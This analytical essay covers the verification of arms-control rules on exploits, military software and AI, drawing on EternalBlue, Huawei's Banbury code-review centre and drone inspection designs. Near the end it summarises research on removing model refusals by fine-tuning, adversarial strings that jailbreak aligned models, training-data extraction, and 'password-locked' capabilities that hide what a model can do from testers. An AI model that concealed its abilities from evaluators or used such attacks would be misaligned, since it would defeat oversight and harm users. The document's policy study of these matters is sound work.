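Roguski assumes that the inspecting state will use what it learns for defence, but it could also keep the exploit. Herr and colleagues observe that several parties can hold the same vulnerability at once without taking it from one another. A government that reported the flaw to the maker would protect everyone else's computers as well as its own, and would give up a weapon it had acquired for free. If a government's engineers could shield its most important systems privately, it might prefer to say nothing and use the exploit on third countries.

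The inspecting state could even use the exploit against the inspected state, which probably runs the same commercial software as everyone else. This would be worse for the inspected state than the outcome Roguski describes.

The owner's one good defence against inspectors using the exploit is to report the flaw to the software's maker, but the resulting patch would also make the exploit useless to the owner. The exploit is therefore likely to lose its value whether or not the inspecting state patches the flaw. The exception is an owner that trusts the inspecting state not to patch the flaw or use it, but a state with that much trust would have less need of inspections.

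Fear of infiltration is already an argument against a neutral inspectorate, and it would be a stronger one if the inspectorate held exploits. According to DeSombre Bernsen, North Korea has repeatedly tried to steal tools and exploits from individual vulnerability researchers since 2022. An office that held several governments' exploits would be a far more attractive target.

### EternalBlue

In 2017 the NSA lost control of an exploit called EternalBlue, and the case tested most of these steps. The exploit attacked a flaw in Windows, and the agency had kept the exploit secret for about five years. SC Magazine, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that EternalBlue was so powerful that some NSA staff wanted to tell Microsoft about the flaw, but the agency decided against it.

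In August 2016 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing NSA exploits. According to the Daily Herald's *NSA never intended for its hacking tool to get out*, the agency warned Microsoft after learning that someone had stolen EternalBlue, and Microsoft issued a patch in March 2017. By warning Microsoft, the NSA itself chose to give up the exploit once someone else had the code.

The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue about a month after the patch. Fortune (2017) quoted an expert who believed that the release contained several dozen exploits, some of them zero-days. EternalBlue was no longer a zero-day because of the patch, but it still worked. In May other attackers built it into WannaCry, a program that locked the files on a victim's computer and demanded payment. WannaCry infected more than 300,000 computers, and the White House called an emergency meeting of cabinet-level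 officials.

Many owners had not installed the patch. International Business Times' *WannaCry Ransomware Attack* adds that the NSA had not made the danger of the flaw clear to the public. The agency had reason to be discreet, because a prominent warning would have shown attackers where to look. An inspecting state that found a serious flaw would face the same choice between warning everyone and fixing it quietly.

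The Daily Herald also points out that the Shadow Brokers released finished exploits instead of a description of the flaw, so even a novice could do damage with them. This is a reason to keep inspectors away from working code. But a defender needs only a description, so withholding the code alone would not preserve the value of the inspected state's weapon.

The case supports Roguski on the point that matters to a government. EternalBlue was already worthless against a rival that had installed the March patch, two months before WannaCry. It remained dangerous to hospitals, companies and households that were slow to update, but a state doesn't build such a weapon to attack them.

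### How long exploits last if nobody shows them

How much the owner loses in an inspection depends on how long the exploit would otherwise have survived. If someone else is going to report the flaw next month, the owner loses only a month by showing it today. Two American studies tried to measure this in 2017. Both are out of date, since they describe software and search methods from before AI models could look for flaws, but they remain useful for seeing what a negotiator can and cannot learn from such figures.

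Ablon and Bogart obtained data from a private group of researchers who had found vulnerabilities and written exploits for them between 2002 and 2016. They checked whether outsiders had since discovered each flaw. Of the 207 exploits, 38 percent used flaws that were still unknown to the public and 40 percent used flaws that were known. For the rest, the flaw's status was uncertain, or the flaw had disappeared from current versions of the product when programmers rewrote the code for other reasons.

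For 127 of the exploits, Ablon and Bogart could calculate a lifetime from the day the group found the flaw to the day it became public. Many were still secret when the study ended, so a simple average of the completed lifetimes would have been too low. They instead used the Kaplan–Meier estimate, a method from medical research. It counts a still-secret exploit among those at risk of disclosure until observation ends, then removes it without counting it as disclosed.

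A quarter of the exploits were public within 1.51 years and half within 5.07 years, while a quarter stayed secret for more than 9.53 years. The best-known result, an average life of 6.9 years, is partly an extrapolation, because Ablon and Bogart fitted a curve to estimate how long the exploits that were not yet public would last. They also reported that outsiders discover and disclose about 5.7 percent of a stockpile within a year.

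Herr and colleagues instead used public records to collect 2,679 reports of mostly serious vulnerabilities in four products, and counted how many had a second, independent finder.

| Product | Vulnerabilities | Found more than once | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome browser, 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
| Firefox browser, 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android operating system, 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
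| OpenSSL encryption library, 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

These figures are from October 2017. The first version of the paper, published in July, gave higher figures, which The Hill's *Study shows hacking techniques harder to keep secret than first thought* reported as 15 to 20 percent within a year. Later that month, Herr and Schneier (2017) announced in *What You See Is What You Get* that the paper contained two mistakes. The revised paper explains that the team had relied on Chrome's own labels for duplicate reports. Google's automatic testing system had generated many of the duplicates, and in other cases one person had reported the same flaw repeatedly.

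Even the corrected rates do not measure how fast others find the flaws in a secret stockpile. Herr and colleagues could count a second finder only between the first report and the public patch, because afterwards nobody has much reason to report the flaw again. In Chrome, 68 percent of the second reports that came within a year arrived in the first month. The rates would probably have been higher with a longer window, and they leave out criminals and intelligence agencies, who do not report what they find. But flaws reported to makers may be easier to find than those a government chooses to keep. Herr and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot say how their rates apply to an intelligence agency's stockpile.

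RAND's data come closer to such a stock, but they are secret and come from a single group. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* notes another limitation, which is that RAND counted flaws that became public, whereas critics of secrecy mainly fear that an adversary will find the same flaw and keep quiet about it.

The next table compares different yearly loss rates, assuming each stays constant. At a rate of r, an exploit's chance of lasting n years is (1 − r)ⁿ.

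| Yearly loss | Chance of lasting 5 years | Chance of lasting 10 years | Average life |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND's yearly figure) | 75% | 56% | 17 years |
| 13.5% (implied by RAND's average life) | 48% | 23% | 6.9 years |
| 20% (top of the July 2017 range) | 33% | 11% | 4.5 years |
| 50% (hypothetical) | 3% | 0.1% | 1.4 years |

The first two rows come from the same RAND study but differ widely. The study's survival data, in which a quarter of exploits lasted more than 9.53 years, fit the second row much better. Part of the gap may arise because the survival analysis left out exploits against abandoned products, which tend to last. Extrapolating from the 5.7 percent figure gives exploit lifetimes more than twice as long as RAND found.

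For inspection, the range matters more than the exact rate. By RAND's average, a state that showed an exploit would give up about seven years of possible use, and at a rate of 20 percent it would give up less than five. Ablon and Bogart found no significant differences in exploit lifetime by type of flaw, operating system, type of attack, or whether the product's source code was public, so the state could not limit the damage by showing only the exploits that were about to expire.

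The interviews also suggest that using an exploit seldom makes it useless. The researchers who wrote the exploits said that most became useless because of routine changes to the code, and some because of independent discovery. None believed that a customer had exposed an exploit by using it, though customers rarely told them what they did with the exploits. If they are right, a government may put an exploit at greater risk by showing it once to a rival than by using it for years.

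### What governments already give up

Governments reveal some vulnerabilities voluntarily. In the United States, officials from several agencies decide through the Vulnerabilities Equities Process whether to report a flaw to the product's maker or keep it for intelligence, police or military use. Herr and colleagues describe the likelihood that someone else will find the flaw as an important factor, because keeping quiet about a flaw that others also know about leaves American computers exposed and gives the government no lasting advantage.

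Fidler reports that the Obama administration described its policy as a "bias" towards disclosing software flaws, with exceptions, but did not make clear what "bias" meant. The administration explained the policy after the discovery in April 2014 of Heartbleed, a flaw in the encryption software that up to two-thirds of websites relied on. Two teams had found Heartbleed within days of each other, after it had gone unnoticed for years.

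Roguski writes that even states with disclosure policies report only around 90 percent of the vulnerabilities they discover. His source is one American official, Admiral Michael Rogers, then the head of US Cyber Command, speaking to a Senate committee in 2016, so the figure does not support a claim about governments in general. It also doesn't measure how valuable the withheld vulnerabilities are. The 10 percent that officials keep presumably includes the flaws they value most, and an inspector would be asking to see that 10 percent.

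The NSA kept EternalBlue secret for years. In *WannaCry and Vulnerabilities*, Schneier infers from the dates that the agency found the flaw after 2010, when the government set up its process for deciding whether to disclose such flaws. He argues that a process that left something so dangerous unpatched for years was not serving national security very well. That is a fair criticism of the result, but it does not account for what the agency gained from the exploit in the meantime, which officials would also have weighed.

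In November 2017 Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, rejected calls to disclose every flaw immediately as "tantamount to unilateral disarmament". Besides the loss of the tool, Roguski cites a lack of trust, because the United States cannot see what Russia and China do with the flaws they discover. When the United States reports a flaw to Microsoft, it helps protect Chinese computers as well, with no assurance of similar reports in return.

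China's rules add to the suspicion. Since September 2021, companies have had to report flaws in their products to the industry ministry within two days of discovering them. The ministry can therefore learn of a flaw before a patch exists, and could pass it to the intelligence services. DeSombre Bernsen describes a broader effort since 2016 to channel exploits from across East Asia to China's military and intelligence agencies, partly to keep the United States from getting them.

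Joyce's comparison with disarmament fits the exploits that a government most wants to keep, but a 90 percent disclosure rate also shows that governments will destroy a potential weapon when they judge that its risks exceed its uses. In the American process, officials decide flaw by flaw whether and when to disclose. A treaty that opened the stockpile to inspectors would take that choice away, first for the flaws that officials had already decided to keep.

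### When the search for flaws gets faster

If other people find flaws faster, a stockpile of exploits loses value faster. Automation was already contributing to this in 2017. ClusterFuzz, the Google testing system whose duplicate reports had inflated the July figures, feeds junk data to Chrome until the browser crashes, then reports crashes that suggest a vulnerability. When ClusterFuzz and an outside researcher found the same flaw, Herr and colleagues counted it as a second discovery, reasoning that a widely available tool makes attackers more likely to find the same flaws as defenders.

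In mid-2025, DeSombre Bernsen described the search for vulnerabilities as highly manual work in which people read code looking for small mistakes, although some researchers were using AI to help. AI models can now do much of this reading. If two governments run similar models over the same version of Windows, they will probably find many of the same flaws, and so will Microsoft if it runs one first.

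Even before that, people in the exploit trade told DeSombre Bernsen that independent discoveries of the same flaw were becoming more common, because a few large companies make most of the products everyone uses. She concludes that governments can almost never be sure an exploit is theirs alone. Her interviews do not provide a rate for this overlap, and neither of the 2017 rates can be used instead.

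Whether stockpiles will shrink is also uncertain. The models that help Microsoft find a flaw can also help an intelligence agency find the next one and write the exploit, which would shorten the six to eighteen months that a replacement used to take. Programmers also keep adding code with new mistakes in it. Stockpiles might stay as large as before while each exploit lasts a much shorter time.

Roguski's argument would be weaker in one respect if exploits stayed secret for less time. If half of all exploits became public every year, as in the last row of the table above, showing one to an inspector would deprive its owner of about 1.4 years of expected use, compared with nearly seven by RAND's average. Cheap replacements would reduce the loss further. A government that expected its exploits to become public soon might be more willing to disclose them to inspectors or to the makers of the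 software.

But an inspection would also be less useful to the inspecting state, because an owner that can rebuild its stockpile in weeks may have quite different exploits soon after the inspectors leave. Short-lived exploits also encourage early use. An owner can hold an exploit in reserve for a possible war if it expects the exploit to last seven years, but has a reason to use it sooner if it expects only a few months. During a crisis, that could make a government more likely to attack before it had to. Announcing an inspection would add to the pressure, because the owner would know the date by which its exploits were likely to become useless.

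## What reading the code can and cannot establish

A state that showed inspectors its exploits would lose most of their value. Even if it accepted that loss, or showed them code that would lose less value when disclosed, such as the software that controls a drone, inspectors would still have to find out whether they had seen all of the code, whether the machines ran that same code, whether analysis could determine if the code complied with the treaty, and whether the code would stay the same after the inspection.

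No armed force is known to have given a rival this kind of access, but companies have given it to foreign governments. The longest and best-documented case is British.

### Huawei's source code in Banbury

British telephone companies had bought a great deal of equipment from Huawei, a Chinese manufacturer, and the government wanted to manage the risk. In November 2010 Huawei opened the Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) in Banbury, Oxfordshire, under an agreement with the government. Analysts there read Huawei's source code and tested its equipment. The centre had 39 staff at the end of 2020, according to the *Huawei Cyber Security Evaluation Centre (HCSEC) Oversight Board Annual Report 2021*. The staff needed the same security clearance as members of the British intelligence services.

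These analysts worked for Huawei. A parliamentary committee proposed that GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, should employ them instead. A UK government review rejected this, mainly so that the analysts would keep full access to equipment, code and design teams. An oversight board chaired by the head of the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), a part of GCHQ, commissioned a yearly audit to protect their independence. The analysts were vetted and had a permanent laboratory, the source code and the equipment itself, which are about the best conditions arms inspectors could hope for.

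### Has the state shown all of its code?

Completeness is the hardest thing to establish. Even a search of every government network, which Roguski thought necessary, would miss a memory card in a drawer or a server that the state rents from a company.

In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues describe two ways a state could show that it is withholding nothing. It could demonstrate that every possible source of the information feeds into a channel that inspectors monitor, for example because all work of a certain kind takes place at a few sites with limited staff. Or it could offer several kinds of evidence from separate processes, on the assumption that a cheating state would struggle to falsify them all consistently. They warn that in some fields it may be impossible to prove that nothing is missing.

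Exploit development is probably one of those fields. A small team with ordinary computers can write exploits, so no short list of sites would cover everywhere the work could happen. Budgets would give some independent evidence, but exploits cost so little that a state could easily hide the spending in its defence budget.

Weapon-control software is easier to cover because it does nothing until someone loads it into a weapon, and inspectors can count weapons. Suppose a state puts forbidden software on ten of its 1,000 drones. Inspectors who examine 50 at random have about a 40 percent chance of finding at least one of the ten. To have a 95 percent chance, they would have to examine about 260. If half the drones carry the software, a sample of five gives a 97 percent chance. Sampling would therefore expose widespread cheating far more easily than a small reserve, and inspectors would find nothing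 if the state kept the forbidden software in a file until war began.

Honest owners can also fail to show inspectors everything. In 2011 HCSEC discovered that a team at Huawei's headquarters had been sending it only the source code for features that British operators had bought. The HCSEC Oversight Board (2020) believed that HCSEC had received the full code only since 2017. Huawei also had trouble keeping track of what its products contained. In one version of the software for a mobile base station, analysts found 70 complete copies of the OpenSSL encryption library, from four versions, and 304 partial copies, from fourteen versions.

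The NCSC did not believe that the Chinese state had caused these defects. But a state with records this poor could not make a complete declaration even if it wanted to, and inspectors who later found an undeclared program would have trouble telling whether the state had omitted it by mistake or to cheat.

### Does the machine run the code that inspectors read?

Inspectors read source code, but a drone or a base station runs a compiled program, so an owner could show them harmless source code and load a different program onto the machine. To rule this out, inspectors can use a reproducible build, in which they compile the source code themselves with the owner's tools and settings and compare the result with the program on the machine.

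A cryptographic hash makes the comparison quick. A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string of characters, and always gives the same string for the same file. In an example from *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021), one common function reduces the 39,808 words of the Book of Genesis to 64 characters. Changing a single letter would give a completely different string. It is practically impossible to recover the text from the string or to find a second text with the same string. If two programs have the same hash, inspectors can treat them as identical.

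However, compiling the same source code twice doesn't always produce the same program. Some compilers insert the time of day or the name of a folder. At Huawei, analysts found compilers whose output varied from one run to the next or depended on the computer's settings. The machines Huawei compiled on often held leftovers from earlier jobs, including source code unrelated to the product. HCSEC therefore aimed for "binary equivalence", which allows differences between the two programs as long as the analysts can explain them.

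Reaching even that standard took most of a decade. HCSEC first tried in 2011 and failed. In 2016 Huawei promised to supply everything needed. By 2018 HCSEC had verified one broadband product, but no British operator could install the verified version because it depended on other software versions their networks did not have. In 2019 HCSEC matched eight builds. In 2020 Huawei again supplied eight that met the standard, and promised to extend matching to all its network products sold to British operators from December 2020. The HCSEC Oversight Board doubted that this would last, because Huawei was still treating each match as a special project.

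Matching source code to a finished program need not be as hard as this record suggests. The HCSEC Oversight Board, reporting on 2018, described the ability to do so as a normal side effect of modern software engineering. A well-organised military developer could presumably do much better than Huawei, but it would still have to repeat the work for every variant of a product. Huawei's four British customers, for example, were using five versions of a single 5G base station in 2019.

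Inspectors also have to extract the program that the machine actually runs. If a drone calculates its own hash, its programmers can make it output whatever hash the inspectors expect, so inspectors would need to read the memory chips with their own equipment. They would also want their own compiler, because a compiler can add a backdoor to a program without leaving any trace in its source code, as the computer scientist Ken Thompson showed in 1984.

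A perfect match establishes only that the inspectors have read the right code. The HCSEC Oversight Board said explicitly that a match gives no assurance about the program's quality or security.

### What analysis can prove

Rice's theorem, published by the American mathematician Henry Gordon Rice in 1953, limits what any automatic checker can do. If some programs have a certain property of behaviour and others lack it, no automatic checker can correctly determine for every possible program whether it has that property.

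The proof works by contradiction. It assumes that someone has a perfect checker for the property "never fires without approval". For any program, such as one that searches for a number with some unusual feature, it is possible to write drone software that runs the program, fires without approval if the program ends, and otherwise never fires. To decide whether this drone is safe, the checker would have to determine whether the program ends. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do this for all programs, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

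The theorem is less of an obstacle to inspection than it sounds. It rules out a method that works on every program, but inspectors only need an answer about one. It also assumes unlimited memory, which real computers lack, but this helps little in practice because the number of possible states of a single kilobyte of memory has almost 2,500 digits. More usefully, a treaty could require states to write the regulated part of their software in a form simple enough to check, and treat anything inspectors could not check as a violation.

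Testing gives weaker evidence. If inspectors run 10,000 tests, drawn at random from realistic conditions, and the drone never fires without approval, they can be 95 percent confident that its failure rate in those conditions is below about 3 in 10,000. That result would be useful evidence against accidental faults but almost no evidence against a deliberate trick. A programmer could make the drone drop its restrictions when a radio message contains one particular 64-bit number. Inspectors who tried a million numbers a second would need about 585,000 years to try every possible number, but someone reading the source code might notice the line that checks for it.

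A formal proof is a mathematical argument, checked by a computer, that a program meets a precisely stated requirement for every input. In 2009 Australian researchers completed such a proof for seL4, the core of an operating system, which had about 8,700 lines of code. Writing the proof by hand took about 20 person-years, but AI models can now do much of that work. A formal proof could establish that a drone's release mechanism opens only after a message with a valid operator's signature arrives, provided that the hardware works as its makers describe. It could not establish that the drone recognises civilians, because nobody has a precise statement of what that means.

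Without a proof, a skilled team can keep finding faults without knowing how many are left. In 2018 HCSEC reported several hundred vulnerabilities and other problems to British operators, and in 2019 it reported significantly more. The NCSC attributed the increase to better analysis and a few badly written components, and did not think that Huawei's products had become worse. On one circuit board that handled messages from outside, more than 600 calls to memory-copying functions, about 11 percent of all such calls, used unsafe versions, and each was a possible security flaw. A programmer who wanted to plant a backdoor could hide it among mistakes like these and claim it was accidental if anyone found it.

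Matching the inspected version to the one in use is easier for AI models than for ordinary code, because the machine uses the weights file directly, without compiling it. Harack and colleagues suggest that hashes, which they call fingerprints, could prove that the model in use is the one that inspectors tested. However, AI models are much harder to analyze. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* doubts that interpretability research can yet satisfy the experts, and states that no available method can detect a model's potential harmful outcomes before they occur.

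An owner can also hide an ability on purpose. Harack and colleagues mention "password-locked" capabilities, which a model shows only when its input contains a secret phrase. Testers who don't know the phrase would see a weaker model, and the weights contain no readable line that checks for it. The problem already concerns armed forces, since *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* reports that defence contractors have partnered with leading AI companies to build those companies' models into military systems.

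### After the inspectors leave

The owner of a military device can pass an inspection and then change the device's software, which Harack and colleagues call the software update problem. Replacing a drone's software may take minutes, whereas rebuilding a missile silo takes months and satellites can detect the work. Mittelsteadt accepts that an inspection gives certainty only in the very short term.

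Inspectors could also record the hash of the code they approved and check on later visits that it has not changed. Mittelsteadt imagines a device fitted to the weapon that periodically calculates and broadcasts the hash. The inspecting state would not need to keep a copy of the code.

But a different hash shows only that the software has changed. Armed forces often update software to fix faults and respond to an enemy's new tactics, and a one-character correction changes the hash as thoroughly as a new targeting program would. Inspectors would have to examine each new version or rely on the owner's description of the changes. HCSEC's target was to evaluate each relevant product at least once every two years, which would be far too slow for a drone whose software changes every month.

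Even a small repair can significantly change a product's security. In 2019 HCSEC found critical flaws in Huawei's broadband equipment. Huawei fixed them on time, but its engineers also added a command that switched off some of the product's other protections. Inspectors who approved the original version and accepted the repair without examining it would have missed this.

### Did foreign reviewers gain usable flaws?

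In October 2017 Reuters reported that Hewlett Packard Enterprise had let a Russian defence agency review the source code of ArcSight, a program the Pentagon used to monitor computer networks for attacks. A Chinese law that took effect in June 2017 required foreign suppliers to let the authorities inspect their products and confirm that they were "secure and controllable".

A commentary in The Cipher Brief argued that such reviews help foreign governments steal intellectual property and find vulnerabilities they can use against a product's other customers. Greg Clark, then head of Symantec, told Reuters that source code was best kept secret.

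Several security experts disagreed. TechCentral.ie's *Is source code inspection a security risk?* quotes Charlie Miller, a former NSA hacker who had hunted for flaws for 15 years and found source code "barely advantageous". Peiter Zatko, who once led cybersecurity research at the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, thought people find more flaws by studying the compiled program and fuzzing it with junk data, as ClusterFuzz does to Chrome. Compiling can remove flaws that are visible in the source code or introduce new ones. Steven Bellovin, a Columbia University professor, suspected that the companies were really worried about their intellectual property, since Russian intelligence would find security holes with or without the source code.

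Neither article reports an attack that used a flaw found in one of these reviews. The British case is better evidence that reviewers can find valuable flaws. HCSEC normally told the NCSC, the affected operators and Huawei about a flaw at the same time. In 2019 it found one so serious that it delayed giving Huawei the full details so that Britain could protect its own networks first. The HCSEC Oversight Board does not separate flaws that analysts found by reading source code from those they found by testing, so this case doesn't show how much access to the source code helped.

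Miller and Zatko's argument, even if right about commercial products, does not carry over to weapons. Russia could buy ArcSight and test the compiled program for as long as it liked, so it learned little more from the source code. An adversary cannot buy another state's targeting software, so unless it captures a weapon or steals the code, an inspection might be its only chance to study the program.

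### Why companies agreed

Hewlett Packard Enterprise opened its code because it needed a certificate to sell ArcSight in Russia. Huawei wanted to stay in the British market, and it responded to criticism by announcing that it would spend $2 billion over five years to improve its software engineering. Britain also had the equipment in its own networks and could stop buying more.

In 2020 a contractual matter limited access by restricting the NCSC's freedom to choose which products HCSEC examined, and the HCSEC Oversight Board objected. A decade of openness also did not secure Huawei's place in the market. American sanctions forced it to replace components, and the NCSC concluded in 2020 that it might no longer be able to give sufficient assurance about some of the new products. The UK government ordered operators to remove Huawei from public 5G networks by the end of 2027, according to its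 *Huawei legal notices issued* (2022). The government has since ended the oversight committee's work, according to TelcoTitans' *UK government shutters Huawei oversight committee despite continued presence*.

A military has no commercial reason to show its code to a rival state. The rival could offer access to its own code in return, but each side would then risk its secrets helping the other in a war. The rival could also offer money or an unrelated concession, but these would have to be worth more to the military than its secrets.

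Governments protect even commercial code from such demands. The United States–Mexico–Canada Agreement (USMCA) and the trans-Pacific trade pact, the CPTPP, both bar members from requiring access to source code as a condition of importing or selling software. The USMCA lets regulators and courts demand code for a specific investigation. The CPTPP rule covers only mass-market software and excludes software for critical infrastructure. Neither agreement would stop two states from opening their military code to each other by treaty, but both show that governments consider access to code a serious concession, even between trading partners.

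### A drone that waits for approval

Weapon autonomy is hard to verify because it can depend on software alone. Inspectors have often assumed they would need to see all of a drone's software, since any part they missed might contain an AI program that controlled the weapon. Mittelsteadt proposes a way to inspect much less of the software.

A drone consists of subsystems, such as navigation, fuel management and weapon release. The two states would agree which of these matter to the treaty and make them "verification zones", whose code inspectors may read. Everything else, including the operating system, would fall into "quarantine zones", which stay closed. Inspectors would assume that every quarantine zone contains AI and trace where the weapon-release subsystem gets its instructions. The drone would pass only if every command to fire has to come from code that the inspectors have read, and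 that code takes its orders from a human.

To make the tracing manageable, all instructions to the weapon would go through one short program, a "checkpoint", that rejects commands from unauthorised sources. The checkpoint could also let a navigation AI pass on a target's coordinates but block it from sending the command to fire.

The table compares this proposal with the other mechanisms that Mittelsteadt describes.

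| Mechanism | What it could establish | What the inspecting state would learn | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verification zones | Whether AI inside the drone can fire the weapon | The code for weapon release and its links to other parts | Few existing drones divide neatly into separate zones |
| Hardware inspection | Whether a subsystem contains a chip designed for AI | The types of chip and their layout | Ordinary processors can also run AI, especially in small drones |
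| Hashing | Whether the code has changed | Almost nothing about the code itself | Legitimate updates change the hash too |
| Obfuscation (scrambling code so that it runs but people can't read it) | Whether the code has changed | What the program does, and possibly its vulnerabilities | In 2021, experts could undo the best methods in about a day |
| Monitoring the radio emissions of the drone's electronics | Whether the drone is running unfamiliar code | Patterns that might reveal some of the code | Ageing chips, power lines and jamming also alter the emissions |

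The last of these has some experimental support. Researchers funded by DARPA detected malicious software from a device's emissions more than 99 percent of the time. They were protecting devices from intruders, however, and treaty inspectors would have to deal with an owner trying to fool the sensor. Hardware inspection has probably become less useful since 2021, because many ordinary phone and laptop processors now include circuits for AI.

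Verification zones are the most promising idea, because they narrow the question from the whole drone to one small program. Mittelsteadt assumes that states would keep their best secrets out of any zone they had agreed to open. That may be difficult for the code that controls weapon release, because an enemy who learned how a drone recognises a genuine order might find a flaw that let them block or forge one. In a good design, security depends on a secret key that inspectors never need to see, but real software can fall far short of its design, as Huawei's code did.

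### Political obstacles

Harack and colleagues examined four ways to verify rules about AI in weapons and other mobile devices.

A state could reveal enough of the hardware design to show that the AI has no access to the trigger, or it could show that the drone has too little computing power, memory or electricity for full autonomy. Both seem technically possible, but an adversary could use almost any detail of a weapon's design to develop countermeasures, so states may not tolerate the inspection.

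A state could also prove that an AI model obeys the rules and that the drone runs that model. Hardware might lock a model to a single device so that neither works without the other. Engineers have not yet built such hardware, and doing so might take several years of concentrated effort. A permanent lock would also prevent the updates that armed forces depend on.

The remaining approach is to check how the state uses its weapons. A chip could enforce simple rules and shut the weapon down if its operators broke them, but few commanders would accept a weapon that might switch itself off in battle. The weapon could instead keep a record of its actions for inspectors to examine later.

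Harack and colleagues rate the verifiability of rules on AI-enabled weapons as "very limited" today and only "limited" after five years of serious effort. They expect the same effort to make rules on computing in data centres verifiable. Technology explains part of the difference, but they expect verifying rules on weapons to remain politically difficult even if the technology improves.

These findings apply to a promise that humans will stay in control of weapons, the phrase in China's account of the talks between Presidents Trump and Xi in November 2026. The kind of inspection Mittelsteadt proposes could show that a particular drone, on a particular day, would not fire without a signal from outside, but not whether an officer or a computer at a distant base sends that signal. Requiring an outside signal would still have some value because, as Harack and colleagues point out, such a drone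 has to stay in contact with its base, which limits its range and exposes it to jamming.

Even if a human sends the signal, the code can't show how much that person decided. Under the selective checkpoint described above, an AI could choose every target and an officer could approve each one after looking at it for a second. The software would comply with the treaty, though many people would deny that the officer was in control.

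Records of actual use could reveal this, since they might show what the officer saw and how long the decision took. To let the rival detect later tampering, the state could send it a cryptographic commitment when each record is made. This is a fingerprint that fixes the record's contents without disclosing them. The state could then open the records after the war. The people who examined them would still learn about the state's operations, personnel and equipment. A longer delay would make those secrets less useful to the rival, but it would also postpone the rival's check on whether the state had kept its promise.

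## Why model weights and training data are guarded

A state that shows an exploit to a rival risks losing it. Model weights still work for their owner after an inspection, but an inspector might leave with a copy of the file. In the terms of Coe and Vaynman's model, revealing an exploit shifts strength mostly by weakening its owner, while letting inspectors copy weights does so mostly by strengthening the other side.

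### What a copy saves

Poleg's *The price of the frontier* puts the cost of the most expensive training run so far at hundreds of millions of dollars, roughly ten times as much as GPT-4 in 2023. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI forecast that the largest runs would pass $1 billion by 2027 if costs kept growing at the same rate.

The final training run accounts for only a small part of a developer's spending. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, estimate that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, of which only about $500 million went to the final runs behind released models such as GPT-4.5. The rest paid for experiments, artificial training data, basic research and other development. Budgets have since grown a great deal. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure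 in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, though that figure covers the whole company, not just training.

Leading American AI companies do not publish the size of their best models. The Chinese company Moonshot released the weights of its Kimi K2 model in 2025, and there are about a trillion of them. At one byte each, they take up about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive.

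| How the file is copied | Speed | Time for one terabyte |
|---|---|---|
| Link inside a data centre | 100 gigabits a second | 80 seconds |
| Fast portable drive | 2 gigabytes a second | 8 minutes |
| Office network | 1 gigabit a second | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| Deliberately slow line | 1 megabit a second | 93 days |

If the final training run cost $500 million, someone copying the weights to a portable drive would take a million dollars' worth of training every second. The last row shows that an owner can protect the file by slowing every connection out of the building, but this wouldn't stop an inspector who can plug a drive into the server.

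Whoever steals a model's weights still needs chips to run them. A terabyte of weights just fits into the memory of a server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips, so a government could run one copy cheaply. To run thousands of copies, for example to search for vulnerabilities around the clock, it would need a data centre. A stolen model is therefore worth most to a state that has plenty of chips but no equally good model of its own.

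### What else the weights expose

Developers train their models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help making a nerve agent. The refusals are part of the weights, so anyone with a copy of the weights can train them away. Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, did this to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo with ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents. They used a training service that OpenAI sells, and OpenAI can screen what customers submit to that service but could not screen training done on a copy of the weights elsewhere.

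This risk is easy to exaggerate when the inspecting state is a major power. A government that can train large models can train one that never refuses anything, and a military model may have few refusals to remove. The greater danger is that a thief could take the file from the inspectorate and sell it to people who could never have trained such a model.

The weights also help an adversary to attack the model. An attacker who has them can calculate how each small change to an input would alter the output, make the change that helps most, and repeat until the model gives the wrong answer. Without the weights, the attacker has to guess at changes and observe the results. For a model that recognises targets, the result might be a paint pattern that makes it mistake a tank for a bus. Showing the weights of such a model to others may therefore reduce its military value, much as disclosing an exploit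 would, even though the owner keeps the file.

Keeping model weights secret is only a partial defence against adversarial inputs. In *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, Zou and colleagues (2023) used the weights of open models to calculate strings of text that made those models comply with harmful requests. The same strings often worked on closed models, including ChatGPT, whose weights the team did not have. This result also suggests that retraining may not repair the damage after weights leak, since the new model may share the old one's weaknesses.

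Finally, a rival can learn something about how the developer made the model. The weights file shows the number and size of the network's layers and the precision of the weights. It does not record the order of the training, most of the data, or the failed experiments. Training code and internal measurements would reveal much more about these.

Denain and Wu explain that if most of the money is spent finding out what works, a competitor who already has this knowledge can skip much of the search. In the extreme case, a company that knew all of OpenAI's methods could have made the same 2024 models for $500 million, which is what the final training runs cost and a tenth of what OpenAI spent.

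There is little evidence that companies save this much. Companies that learn from the leaders would be expected to use a larger share of their research computing for final training runs. The share was 22.6 percent at the Chinese company MiniMax and 9.6 percent at OpenAI, but only 12.3 percent at Z.ai, another Chinese company behind the leaders. MiniMax's share also falls to about 12 percent if its video models are left out of the final runs, though this understates the true share. Denain and Wu consider three companies too few to settle the question. A tenfold saving is best treated as the upper limit for a rival.

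### Three kinds of secret in the training data

An inspector checking a claim such as "we did not train this model on nerve agent research" would want to see the training data. The data can be more sensitive than the weights, and different parts of it are sensitive for different reasons.

Some training data is personal. Developers collect web pages that contain names and addresses, and may also train on their customers' conversations. Showing inspectors only the model doesn't fully protect these people, because models memorise some of their training data. Carlini and colleagues (2021), in *Extracting Training Data from Large Language Models*, generated large amounts of text with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, and picked out 1,800 passages that looked memorised. They confirmed that 604 came from the training data, and some of these included people's names, phone numbers and email addresses.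 A regulator that mishandles such data has to answer to courts in its own country, but nobody could make a foreign government delete its copy.

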